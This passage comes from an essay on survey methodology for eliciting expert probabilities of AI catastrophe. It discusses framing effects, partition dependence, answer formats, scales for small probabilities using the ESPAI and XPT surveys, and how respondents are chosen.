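Compared with the other group, people who gave probabilities for fixed dates thought AI experience was more likely by dates before about 2050 and less likely by later dates. A test of the 50 per cent date alone therefore misses the effect of the question format.

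Part of the difference late in the century probably arises because this survey's fixed-probability format did not let respondents answer "never". In a separate question, the researchers' mean probability that AI would never have subjective experience was 29 per cent. Anyone with a belief like that cannot truthfully name a year when the probability will reach 90 per cent. Dreksler and colleagues accept that omitting the option may have made these forecasts earlier and less reliable.

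Analysts therefore cannot apply ESPAI's twofold gap at the 50 per cent point as a fixed correction to other surveys. The results may differ because the surveys offered different dates. ESPAI offered no date more than 40 years away for HLMI, while Dreksler and colleagues offered 2100, and respondents may treat the range of dates as a hint about when the event is likely. The surveys also asked about different events, so only an experiment that varied the dates for a single event could confirm this explanation.

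Some evidence supports asking for values at fixed probabilities in ordinary forecasts. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, had 1,147 people forecast quantities such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. In one format people divided 100 per cent among fixed ranges of values, and in the other they gave values for fixed probabilities. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and last forecasting surveys was 0.26 with fixed ranges and 0.58 with fixed probabilities.

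This suggests that fixed probabilities are better for identifying skilled forecasters, but it does not show which format comes closer to what people believe. Zhu and colleagues used a different scoring rule for each format, which may explain some of the difference, and some people gave impossible answers in the fixed-probability format, such as a lower value for a higher probability. An exchange rate always has a value, but a catastrophe may never happen, so fixed dates are the better choice for questions about catastrophe. Someone who thinks the total risk is 3 per cent can't say when it will reach 10 per cent.

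### Telling a framing effect from a difference in meaning

The designer can check whether two questions mean the same thing by looking for a possible future in which the correct answer is yes to one and no to the other. The two questions must also have the same deadline and make the same assumptions.

If two questions cover exactly the same futures, any difference between randomly assigned groups, beyond what chance would produce, is a framing effect. If question B covers every future that question A does, plus others, then A should get lower answers or the same ones. Lower answers for A may simply reflect its narrower meaning. Higher answers for A, as with ESPAI's loss-of-control version, mean that the wording has influenced people's judgments or that they have misread it. If each question covers futures that the other excludes, either could reasonably get the higher answers, and the comparison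 does not reveal a framing effect.

Dreksler and colleagues asked some researchers how likely it was that AI systems able to experience pain and suffering would exist by 2100. The mean answer was 41 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for AI systems with subjective experience of any kind. Suffering is only one kind of subjective experience, so the figure for it should be lower. The word "suffering" may have distorted the answers, but the gap can be explained without assuming that it did.

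Respondents may not see the relationship that the designer intended between two versions of a question. After they answer one version, the survey can show them the other and ask whether either event could happen without the other. If the gap between the groups given different versions remains among people who say the events are the same, misreading probably doesn't explain it. If the gap disappears among them, the wording probably changed what people thought the question meant.

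Some changes in wording have little effect, so a small edit to a question does not always make its results incomparable with earlier ones. ESPAI asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research and gave half the respondents an extra example of such research, on reducing bias in AI models. The two groups' answers, 1,329 in total, did not differ significantly, so the organisers combined them.

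A large gap between separate surveys may have little to do with wording. When Kestin and Soares adapted ESPAI's general question for their lecture audience, the median answer before the lecture was in the range of 40 to 60 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in ESPAI. They had added an assumption about outside intervention, but they also offered ranges instead of an open box, and their survey took place more than two years after ESPAI, among people who had chosen to attend a talk on the subject. The added assumption may therefore account for much of the gap or almost none of it.

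For a headline estimate, designers should first ask a general question that names no particular cause, then ask about specific causes. If there are enough respondents, designers should randomly assign some of them a different wording with the same meaning, and publish both results with the full text of each question. Readers can then see how much the estimate depends on the wording.

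## Choosing the answer categories

A survey can ask for views on AI catastrophe as a single number, probabilities for listed outcomes that must add up to 100 per cent, a phrase such as "unlikely", or free text. The choice affects the numbers people give and what those numbers mean.

### The pull towards an equal split

Someone who knows nothing about next week's weather might give each day a 1 in 7 chance of being the hottest. Psychologists call this starting point an ignorance prior. It depends on how the person divides up the possibilities, and Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, argued that differently worded questions about the same event can suggest different divisions. People considering whether Sunday "will be hotter than any other day next week" tend to think of two possibilities, yes and no, and start from 1 in 2. People considering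 whether "the hottest day of the week will be Sunday" tend to think of seven days and start from 1 in 7.

In one of their experiments, people read that a company would offer jobs to 10 of its 100 applicants, along with part of a recommendation letter that described one applicant, K.T., as bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways. For 32 people, the wording of the question suggested only that she would or would not get an offer, and their median probability that she would was 40 per cent. For another 41, it suggested a comparison with the other applicants, and their median was 23 per cent.

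Psychologists call this drift towards an equal split partition dependence. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated several of the experiments with 603 Americans and mostly found smaller effects in the same direction. The medians for K.T. were 70 and 50 per cent. For the chance that the hottest day would fall between Monday and Friday, an equal split over days gives 5 in 7. The wording that suggested seven days raised the median from 60 to 71 per cent, so it doesn't simply make people more cautious.

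The effect did not clearly appear for the least likely event they tested, that IBM's share price would rise more than those of 29 other large companies. The medians were 10 and 5 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. Among people who answered this item first, the means were 22 and 14 per cent, and the difference was significant in one of two statistical tests, so answering other items first may have hidden an effect. The evidence is therefore weakest for small probabilities like those in surveys on catastrophe.

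In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) studied how people assign probabilities to events that somebody else has listed. In five studies, the answers leaned towards an equal split across the listed events. This bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis, a field that routinely uses such probabilities, showed it. AI researchers know a great deal about AI, but nobody has experience of its effects after it surpasses people at everything, so their knowledge may reduce the bias less on questions about those effects than on questions about next year's models.

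### How much a small belief can grow

Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, modelled a stated probability as a mixture of the support a person sees for an event and an equal split. If the support is the person's belief, *w* is the weight on the equal split, and *n* is the number of categories, then

*stated probability* = (1 − *w*) × *belief* + *w* × 1/*n*

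Suppose a researcher believes the probability of catastrophe is 1 per cent. With five categories and a weight of 10 per cent, the researcher would report 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9 per cent. The table gives the results for two invented weights.

| Categories on the form | Equal split | Report of a 1% belief, *w* = 10% | Report of a 1% belief, *w* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5.9% | 10.8% |
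| 5 | 20% | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

The effect is proportionally largest for small probabilities. With five categories and a 10 per cent weight on an even split, a 30 per cent belief barely changes, to 29 per cent, while a 1 per cent belief nearly triples. A designer could get a lower figure for catastrophe just by dividing the other outcomes more finely.

The weight can't be the same for everyone. The formula implies that a person who answers zero has a weight of zero. The median XPT superforecaster gave extinction from AI a probability of 0.38 per cent. If that person was thinking of two possibilities, the equal split contributed *w* × 50% to the answer, so the weight was less than 0.8 per cent.

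### ESPAI's five outcomes

ESPAI's question about the long-run effects of HLMI has the form that Fox and Clemen studied. Its five outcomes are "extremely good", "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad", so an equal split would give each 20 per cent.

The median for "extremely bad" was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell from 14 per cent in 2022 to 9 per cent in 2023, when 2,704 people answered. Grace and colleagues report that Zhang and co-authors asked 524 participants nearly the same question in 2019 and found a median of 2 per cent.

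A median of 5 per cent shows that most people didn't divide the total equally. A low answer also limits how strong the bias can have been. With five categories, the equal split contributes *w* × 20% to the answer, so *w* can't be above 25 per cent for someone who wrote 5 per cent, or above 10 per cent for someone who wrote 2 per cent. Within those limits, quite different beliefs could produce the same answer.

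| Weight on the equal split | Belief behind an answer of 5% | Belief behind an answer of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2% |
| 5% | 4.2% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 0% |
| 20% | 1.3% | Not possible |
| 25% | 0% | Not possible |

A median far below 20 per cent therefore doesn't show that the bias was absent. The typical respondent may have believed 5 per cent, or believed about 1 per cent and given a higher answer because of the bias. The 36 per cent of respondents who gave zero to "extremely good", "extremely bad" or both clearly resisted the bias on at least one category. But they may have ruled out those outcomes first and then divided the total too evenly among the rest.

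The form had five categories every year, so the number of categories can't explain the differences between years. If the average weight was 10 per cent in both 2022 and 2023, the 5-point fall in the mean means that average belief fell by about 5.6 points. Trends on an unchanged form are therefore more trustworthy than the level in any one year, though other things may have changed between years. Zhang and co-authors invited people who had published at the same two conferences as ESPAI's 2022 sample, so the choice of conferences doesn't explain their lower median. The lower median could reflect a change of opinion, a difference in who replied, or the preceding questions.

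The gap between this question and ESPAI's general question in 2023 is not a reliable measure of the bias. The general question had a box for one number, which suggests two possibilities and an equal split of 50 per cent. Its mean was 16.2 per cent, against 9 per cent for "extremely bad". If the number of categories caused the whole difference of 7.2 points, the weight on the equal split would be 7.2/30, or 24 per cent, where 30 is the difference in points between the two equal splits. But respondents cannot all have shared that weight, because at least half of those who answered the general question wrote 5 per cent or less, which with a 50 per cent split requires a weight of 10 per cent or less. The events and conditions in the two questions also differed, so partition dependence may account for some of the gap, but nobody can say how much.

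### An experiment to measure the pull

A split-ballot experiment could settle this, though nobody appears to have run one on AI catastrophe. Two groups would read the same descriptions of ESPAI's five outcomes, with the same instruction to assume that HLMI will exist. One group would enter five probabilities. The other would enter two, one for "extremely bad" and one for "any of the other four outcomes".

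Everyone has to see all five descriptions. If the second group read only "extremely bad" and "anything else", nothing would remind them of the good outcomes, and an unpacking effect could produce the same result as partition dependence.

Suppose the mean for "extremely bad" is 9 per cent with five boxes and 12 per cent with two. An equal split would give 20 per cent with five boxes and 50 per cent with two, a difference of 30 points, so the average weight on the equal split is 3/30, or 10 per cent. The average belief is then (9 − 2)/0.9, or about 7.8 per cent. If answers vary as much as they did on ESPAI's general question, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3-point difference would require about 1,000 people in each group. ESPAI's 2023 sample was large enough for that.

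A smaller survey could ask each person several overlapping questions and estimate the weight from their answers. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, developed such a method for expert surveys completed online or in a workbook. However, people remember their previous answer and adjust the next one to match it. The amount of bias depended on the order of the questions and whether they were on the same page, but careful arrangement did not remove it. Randomly assigning each person to see only one form avoids this problem, so it is the better choice when there are enough respondents.

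The simpler remedy of letting people give a range may not work, even if their belief is itself a range. Two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that people's lower and upper probabilities also depended on how they divided up the possibilities.

### What an open question measures

An open question may seem the most neutral form because it offers no categories that could influence the answer. In the summer of 2024, a University College London survey of 4,260 AI researchers included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. Only 3.4 per cent mentioned existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse with 9.9 and misinformation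 with 8.8.

The 3.4 per cent is a share of people, while ESPAI's 5 per cent is a probability. If every researcher put the chance of extinction from AI at 5 per cent but was more troubled by fake videos, the median probability would be 5 per cent and nobody would name extinction as their greatest worry. Conversely, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.5 per cent might name it because nothing else would be as bad.

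An open question with room for one answer mostly measures what comes to mind first. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser reported in 1981 that when they asked Americans what was most important for children to learn to prepare them for life, about 62 per cent chose "to think for themselves" from a list. Only about 5 per cent gave an answer of that kind when there was no list. Most of those who would have chosen it evidently did not think of it unprompted.

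ESPAI's list of eleven scenarios gives a similar contrast for AI. For each scenario, including one in which a powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe, more than 30 per cent of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. Respondents could express concern about all eleven, so this figure isn't directly comparable with 3.4 per cent either. But given this result, it is hard to argue that the other 96.6 per cent of the London sample consider the danger negligible.

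O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that few AI researchers put existential risk first, and their question supports that conclusion. They also object that ESPAI makes researchers give predictions and doesn't let them express other ways of thinking about risk. This objection is fair when someone uses ESPAI to show what researchers care about most, because a researcher can report a 5 per cent probability of extinction without thinking about it before or after the survey.

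An open question still needs answer categories, but analysts create them afterwards and respondents never see them. The London team counted "alignment and control" (4.0 per cent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 per cent) separately from its headline category. It put an answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" under "disempowerment", although that answer might well describe ESPAI's event. Adding both categories to the headline figure of about 3 per cent gives at most 8.4 per cent, since some answers may have been counted more than once. The headline could therefore be about 3 or 8 per cent, depending on how the analysts group the answers.

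### Agreement and words for probability

A designer can judge any other answer format by working out which beliefs would lead to each answer. Agree–disagree items, such as Michael and colleagues' item about nuclear war, do badly on this test.

The London survey had a similar item, stating that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. Of the respondents, 51 per cent agreed, 24 per cent disagreed and 25 per cent chose neither. Someone who thinks it has a 95 per cent chance of arriving could reasonably disagree, because a 95 per cent chance is not a certainty. Those who chose neither might think the chance is 50 per cent, have no opinion, or be unsure of the term, which the organisers did not define. Some people also tend to agree with any statement they are given. Such items can show which groups are more inclined to accept a statement, but nobody can convert the answers into probabilities.

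Words for probability are closer to what the designer wants, but different people understand the same words differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the report, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

For some of its questions, ESPAI avoided this by printing numbers beside the words. "Very unlikely" meant below 10 per cent and "unlikely" meant 10 to 40 per cent. These categories work well enough for ordinary events, but they hide most of the disagreement about catastrophe. The XPT's medians of 0.38 per cent for superforecasters and 3 per cent for AI experts would both fall under "very unlikely", as would ESPAI's 5 per cent.

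Combining the labels loses still more information. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current methods was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence. On ESPAI's definitions, that group could include people who put the chance at 1 per cent and people who put it at 39 per cent, so it would be wrong to report that three-quarters of respondents had ruled it out.

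### Choosing a form and checking for gaps

Designers should write down the sentence they hope to publish and choose a question format that could support it. To report that "the median researcher gives a probability of 5 per cent", they need to ask for a numerical probability of a defined event. "Few researchers name extinction as their main worry" requires an open question, asked before any list or mention of extinction. To report which of several futures researchers expect, designers should ask respondents to divide 100 per cent among them, and the published results should show what an equal split would give each future, for comparison.

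For a headline probability, a single box is the best default. It may inflate low estimates more than a longer list would, but its result doesn't depend on how finely the designer divides the non-catastrophic outcomes. If the survey is large enough, a random subset of respondents can get the longer list.

If extinction, collapse and disempowerment each have their own yes-or-no question, the bias may affect each answer separately. For someone with a total belief of 1 per cent and a weight of 10 per cent, the three answers would add up to 0.9% + 3 × 5%, or 15.9 per cent. It is safer to ask first for the probability that any of the three will happen, and then for each one's share of that total. The shares may still drift towards a third each, but this will not change the total already recorded.

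A list must also cover every outcome, and an "other" box is not enough to ensure this, because people are poor at noticing what is missing. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues showed people a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start. When they removed several major causes, the share of failures people attributed to "all other problems" should have risen from about 8 to about 47 per cent, but it rose only to 14. Only 115 of the 1,345 ESPAI respondents used the "other" box in its list of concerns, although three-quarters of those who did thought that what they had added deserved substantial or extreme concern.

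Before running a survey, designers can test its answer categories by writing short descriptions of about ten possible futures, including some that are hard to classify, and asking test respondents to place each in a category. If respondents can't place a future anywhere, the list has a gap. If they disagree about where it belongs, the categories need better definitions. ESPAI's five outcomes, for example, would be worth testing with a future in which AI rules kindly and for ever, which one person might call extremely good and another extremely bad.

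When the designer suspects that an outcome is missing but isn't sure that it matters, half the sample can get a list that names it and the other half a list that leaves it to "other". Naming the outcome is likely to increase its reported probability in any case, because a new category gets its own share of the equal split. With six categories and a 10 per cent weight on the equal split, that share is about 1.7 percentage points, so only a clearly larger increase suggests that the shorter list left out something respondents believed.

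## Choosing a scale for small probabilities

Even a question that asks for a single answer needs a scale, such as a percentage, a "1 in X" figure, a count out of a thousand or a mark on a line. The choice matters little for a probability near a half, but for a rare event it may matter more than anything else in the design. The most striking evidence is an experiment that the XPT organisers ran on the public.

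### Two answers from the same people

The organisers first asked 912 college graduates for percentages. The graduates' median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent, close to the XPT experts' 6 per cent. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the organisers then went back to the same people with a list of ten events whose probabilities are known, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). This time the graduates filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

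| Median probability by 2100 | Percentage, no examples | "1 in X", after ten examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

By comparison, the XPT's AI experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of 8 on extinction from AI. The change also matters for policy because, with eight billion people alive, a 2 per cent chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a chance of 1 in 30 million means about 270.

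One possible explanation is that asking for percentages raises the answers. People who rarely deal with small probabilities may treat 1 or 2 per cent as the smallest amount worth writing down, whether they mean 1 in 50 or 1 in 300,000. As an example, Karger said that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, told an interviewer she was an optimist about extinction from AI and then put the chance at about 15 per cent. The 2022 paper *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* reviews research consistent with this, noting that people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events.

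The other explanation is that a list of lottery-like events pulls answers down. In later work, the organisers removed the lowest probabilities from the list, and several people chose the lowest one that remained. Karger was unsure whether these people were bad at judging probabilities or only meant that the risk was very low. Either way, their answers depended on where the list ended, so they can't be precise measurements of belief.

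Answers to another of the survey's questions weakly support 5 per cent over 1 in 15 million. The graduates' median forecast for the year of human extinction was 2500. If there is an even chance of extinction by then and the yearly risk is constant, the chance by 2100 is about 11 per cent. The forecast is consistent with 1 in 15 million only if nearly all the risk comes after 2100. The support is weak because people may choose a date a few centuries away for the same reason that they choose a small whole percentage, which is that such numbers come to mind easily.

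### Separating the scale from the examples

The organisers changed the scale and added the examples at the same time, so their results cannot show how much each change contributed. The respondents were also answering for the second time, though it seems very unlikely that repetition alone would change the median by a factor of 750,000.

A two-by-two experiment would separate the effects. Each person would answer one of four versions, assigned at random. In the table below, the top-left and bottom-right figures are the survey's medians for extinction from any cause, and the other two are invented.

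| | No examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10,000 |
| "1 in X" | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 15 million |

With these figures, changing only the scale would lower the answer by a factor of 50, and adding only the examples would lower it by a factor of 500. If the two effects were independent, together they would lower it by a factor of 25,000 (50 × 500). The actual factor was 750,000, so combining them would lower the answer by a further factor of 30. That could happen if the examples gave people very small numbers to imitate and the "1 in X" blank made such numbers easy to write.

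The examples should use the same notation as the answer, so people giving percentages would see lightning as 0.0003 per cent. Otherwise some people would have to convert between notations and others would not. It would also be worth adding two groups, one for each scale, that see only common events, such as a die landing on five. If common examples raise the answers and rare ones lower them, people are basing their answers at least partly on the examples.

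The experiment need not be large. If individual answers typically differ from the average by a factor of a thousand, about 140 people in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a tenfold difference between two groups. Six groups would need about 850 people, fewer than a third of ESPAI's 2023 respondents.

This experiment would show what changes people's answers, but not which version of the question produces the most accurate ones. To find that out, designers can ask about rare events with known frequencies. Karger described such a study, led by the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking gave more accurate answers than others, but Karger didn't know whether the pattern would last.

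### Whether AI researchers would do the same

As of September 2024, the institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters, and nobody appears to have published such a test since. One of LEAP's researchers has said that the panel includes tests of framing and that results will follow. The panel's survey of May and June 2026 included questions about AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports no comparison of formats. The experts' medians ranged from 0.08 per cent by 2030, if AI progress is slow, to 10 per cent by 2100, if it is rapid, so experts will write fractions of a per cent when they think the risk is that low.

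Experts probably react less strongly than the public, because many already have a view about AI risk and most use numbers at work. But according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), AI researchers' answers in the first ESPAI depended on the question format for every prediction the organisers asked about. Even a much weaker effect could be large. If experts reacted half as strongly as the public, measured on a logarithmic scale, their answers would change by a factor of about 870, and 5 per cent would become 0.006 per cent.

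Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, gives four reasons in AI Impacts' FAQ to doubt that the survey's respondents write 5 per cent when they mean a tiny probability.

Grace points out that someone who believes the probability is 0.0001 per cent, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally write 0 or 1. That is true of people who start with a number and round it, but people who start with a feeling that catastrophe is unlikely and look for a number to match might choose a higher one. The graduates show that this can happen, because their median was 5 per cent even though they gave a tiny probability when the question changed.

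The argument from the rest of the distribution is stronger. Many respondents gave 10 per cent or more, and Grace asks whether they too meant something minute. She adds that it would be odd if many people believed figures above 10 per cent but few believed anything near 5. On ESPAI's general question in 2023, 47 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent. Suppose their answers were sincere and everyone else believed one in a million. The median would fall to one in a million, since 53 per cent of respondents would be at that level, but the mean would fall by at most 5.3 percentage points, from 16.2 to about 11 per cent. Grace's argument therefore supports the mean and the finding that nearly half of researchers see a considerable risk. It supports the median only if opinion isn't split into two camps. The sceptics and worried participants in the XPT's follow-up study were split in that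 way, but the organisers had chosen them because they disagreed.

Grace also notes, fairly, that to her knowledge the effect has been seen only once, and that the lower answers may be no more reliable than the usual ones. A change this large among several hundred people was not a sampling fluke, but it is uncertain whether it would occur in other groups. In their paper, Grace and colleagues cite the result as an extreme example of the framing effects that make even aggregate answers an unreliable guide.

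Finally, if seeing examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, those who had thought most about AI should give lower estimates, because they would have come across such examples. In ESPAI, people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. This comparison is weak evidence, because people who already worry about a risk are more likely to think about it.

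The XPT offers a better test, because its organisers recorded forecasts before and after months of argument. The AI experts' median for extinction from AI fell from 6 to 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' from 0.5 to 0.38 per cent. Some experts dropped out and the news changed in the meantime, so the discussion may not have caused the fall. But a fall by half is much smaller than the change among the graduates, so the typical AI researcher who writes 5 per cent is unlikely to believe the probability is one in a million. We can't tell from any of this evidence, however, whether that researcher believes it is 5 per cent or 0.5 per cent.

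### When 50 per cent means "no idea"

Answers of 50 per cent pose a different problem. In 1999 Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that many people who give this answer are using the phrase "fifty-fifty" to say that they don't know. Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (2013) found in *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* that people who compared the phrase with other expressions of probability did place it at 50 per cent. But people can use it both when they know the chances are even, as with a fair coin, and when they know nothing about the event.

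Lohn (2026) argues that policymakers need other ways to express uncertainty about AI besides a single probability, and gives the example of a die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star could be anything from 1 in 6 to 4 in 6, depending on the hidden sides. A person who answers "50 per cent" conceals this uncertainty and appears to know more than they do.

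These answers distort the mean much more than the median. Suppose 8 people in 100 write 50 because they have no idea, and the other 92 give answers that average 5 per cent. The median hardly changes, but the mean rises to 8.6 per cent, and nearly half of that comes from people who meant to express no opinion.

A follow-up question can separate the two meanings by asking anyone who enters 50 to choose between "I think it is about as likely to happen as not" and "I am unsure of the chances". The Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey of older people, has used a similar follow-up. Analysts should keep the original answers and report the mean with and without the 50s from people who said they were unsure.

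### Frequencies and odds

A frequency expresses a probability as a number of cases, such as 5 in 100. Most research on frequencies examines how people react to risks that someone else has stated, not how they produce their own numbers. Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, report that people generally find "1 in 20" riskier than "5 per cent", and "10 in 200" riskier than "1 in 20". If the same is true when people write numbers, they would give a higher probability as a percentage than as a frequency to express the same sense of danger. The graduates' answers changed in that direction, but this effect could hardly explain more than a small part of the change.

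Frequencies may suit risks below 1 per cent, since they avoid decimals. But in the "1 in X" form, the risk falls as X grows, so some people take 1 in 700 to be a greater chance than 1 in 500. Schneider and colleagues advise keeping the second number constant, as in 20 in 10,000 and 14 in 10,000.

The evidence does not show that people understand frequencies better than probabilities in general. Earlier researchers had argued that they do, but *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes a later experiment by Joslyn and Nichols in which people understood a weather forecast better when it was given as a probability.

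Frequencies also require a population to count. Van der Gaag and colleagues asked two cancer specialists to imagine a hundred patients with particular characteristics. The disease was so rare in the Netherlands that the specialists found this very hard or impossible. A survey on AI would have to ask experts to imagine a hundred or a million Earths, and nobody has experience of that either. The specialists were much more comfortable with a vertical line marked with both words and numbers, and gave 150 to 200 probabilities an hour. The line was convenient, but this doesn't show that their answers were accurate. Its words also caused confusion, because the specialists took "improbable", which was placed near 15 per cent, to mean 5 per cent or less.

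Odds compare the chance that an event will happen with the chance that it won't, so a probability of 5 per cent, or 1 in 20, is odds of 1 to 19. People often call the "1 in X" figure odds too. For very small probabilities, the odds and the probability are almost equal, so asking for odds risks confusion with no benefit.

### Logarithmic scales

On a linear slider from 0 to 100 per cent, the distance between 0.1 and 1 per cent is less than a hundredth of the slider's length. If the slider is 500 pixels wide, each pixel covers 0.2 percentage points, so respondents cannot mark 0.1 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 0.1 to 1 per cent is as long as the step from 1 to 10. In medical research, Steven Woloshin and colleagues reported in 2000 that a scale with a magnified, logarithmic section below 1 per cent worked better than asking people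 to fill in a "1 in X" blank.

But the range of a logarithmic scale may influence the answers. If the scale runs from 1 in 10,000 to certainty, its midpoint is 1 per cent. If it starts at 1 in 10 million, the midpoint is about 0.03 per cent. People who are drawn to the middle of a line would therefore give an answer about thirty times lower on the longer scale. This is similar to how people given a list of categories tend to split the probability equally among them.

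A scale that doesn't go low enough excludes some sincere answers. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that the 5th percentile of the non-zero XPT forecasts for extinction from AI was about 1 in 80 million per year, or roughly 1 in a million by 2100. Some forecasters also answered zero, which can't be shown on a logarithmic scale and needs its own box.

A survey can avoid drawing a line by asking in two steps, as a reader suggested to Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. The respondent first chooses a range, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then gives a number within it. This makes people think about the order of magnitude before the exact figure. But the ranges are also answer categories, so a form with one range above 10 per cent and six below would suggest that most reasonable answers are small.

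### Comparison with known risks

Morris, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, explains that estimates of tiny probabilities are unstable because people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight when asked to think about it. The institute planned to test a method from the psychology of perception, in which people say whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one.

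Karger tried this on Rodriguez during their interview. Rodriguez first put the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting below one in a million. Karger then mentioned the figure of 1 in 300,000 for lightning. Rodriguez reasoned that stings were probably the more common cause of death and changed the answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000. The comparison with a rare event raised the answer and made it more accurate, so such comparisons don't always lower estimates. But this is one person's answer about a risk with good statistics, and Karger stressed that nobody yet knew whether the method helps on average.

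A comparison risk should cover the same time span as the question. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues give the yearly risk of an American dying in a flood as 1 in 8 million, which is about 1 in 107,000 over 75 years. Both figures are correct, but a respondent who picks the lowest number on the list would give a very different probability of extinction by 2100 depending on which one the survey showed. The 75-year figure is the right one here because the question also covers about 75 years.

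Designers must also make clear that the comparison is with one person's risk of being killed by lightning, which is very small even though lightning kills people every year. Extinction would kill everyone alive at the time, so its probability is also each living person's chance of dying in it. A respondent who answers 1 in 15 million is therefore saying that extinction is fifty times less likely to kill them than lightning is. A respondent who sees this comparison may want to change their answer, as may one who answered 5 per cent and learns that this is 15,000 times the risk from lightning.

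### A recommended scale

An open percentage box that accepts decimals is currently the best choice for a large survey of AI researchers. Surveyors should tell respondents that they can use as many decimal places as they like, without giving a sample number that could anchor their answers. They should not show a list of rare events before the first answer.

The form should then restate the answer as a frequency. Someone who enters 0.2 would read "0.2 per cent means 2 in 1,000, or 1 in 500" and could confirm or change their answer, and the organisers would save both the original and final answers. Anyone who enters 0 could say whether they mean that the event is impossible or that its probability is too small to estimate, and anyone who enters 50 would get the follow-up question about being unsure.

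The main reason to ask for percentages is that ESPAI's respondents have given them since 2016, so new answers can be compared with old ones. No experiment shows that percentages capture AI researchers' beliefs more accurately than other formats. There is moderate support for translating respondents' answers into another format. Schneider and colleagues recommend giving numbers in more than one format, but the evidence comes from people reading about risks. Asking a follow-up question when someone answers 50 per cent has somewhat better support, because it addresses a known habit and leaves the original answer unchanged. Logarithmic scales and lists of known risks are promising but untested for this purpose, so they are better tried on randomly assigned parts of the sample than used in the headline question.

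After the catastrophe question, the organisers can ask for the probabilities of three or four rare events with known frequencies, such as death from a bee sting, on the same scale. If respondents who gave 5 per cent for extinction also give 5 per cent for an event with a probability of 1 in 50,000, their first answer probably meant little more than "unlikely".

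## Choosing and reaching respondents

Even a well-designed question measures only the beliefs of the people who answer it, so the result can depend on whom the organisers invite and who chooses to reply.

### What counts as expertise

Estimating the probability of AI catastrophe requires several kinds of knowledge. In Carlsmith's six steps, for example, whether anyone can build AI systems that outperform people at science and strategy is a question about the technology, so AI researchers should have an advantage in answering it. But whether companies would use such systems despite the danger, and what governments would do after a trillion-dollar accident, are questions about business and politics, and AI researchers may know no more about these than a well-read lawyer.

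Researchers' technical knowledge is also narrower than the phrase "AI expert" suggests. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) quotes Yampolskiy's point that most researchers specialise in one branch of AI, such as computer vision, and that this does not make them experts in AI safety.

Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents may know little about the non-technical factors, and cite research in which subject specialists forecast poorly. They still consider AI researchers among the people best placed to make an informed guess, because researchers know the technology and its history. O'Donovan and colleagues criticize ESPAI for treating researchers as if they had privileged access to the truth. That is a good objection to using ESPAI's median as an estimate of the risk, but it doesn't apply if the median is used only to describe what AI researchers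 believe.

Whom to ask depends on the claim the survey is meant to test. A designer who wants to know whether people who work in AI are worried has to ask them, even if they forecast badly. For advising a government on the risk, it is better to ask several groups, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) does. Organisers should publish each group's results separately, because a combined figure depends on how many people they recruited from each.

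### Making a list of researchers

A sampling frame is the list from which organisers choose whom to invite. No register of AI researchers exists, so most surveys build a list from publications.

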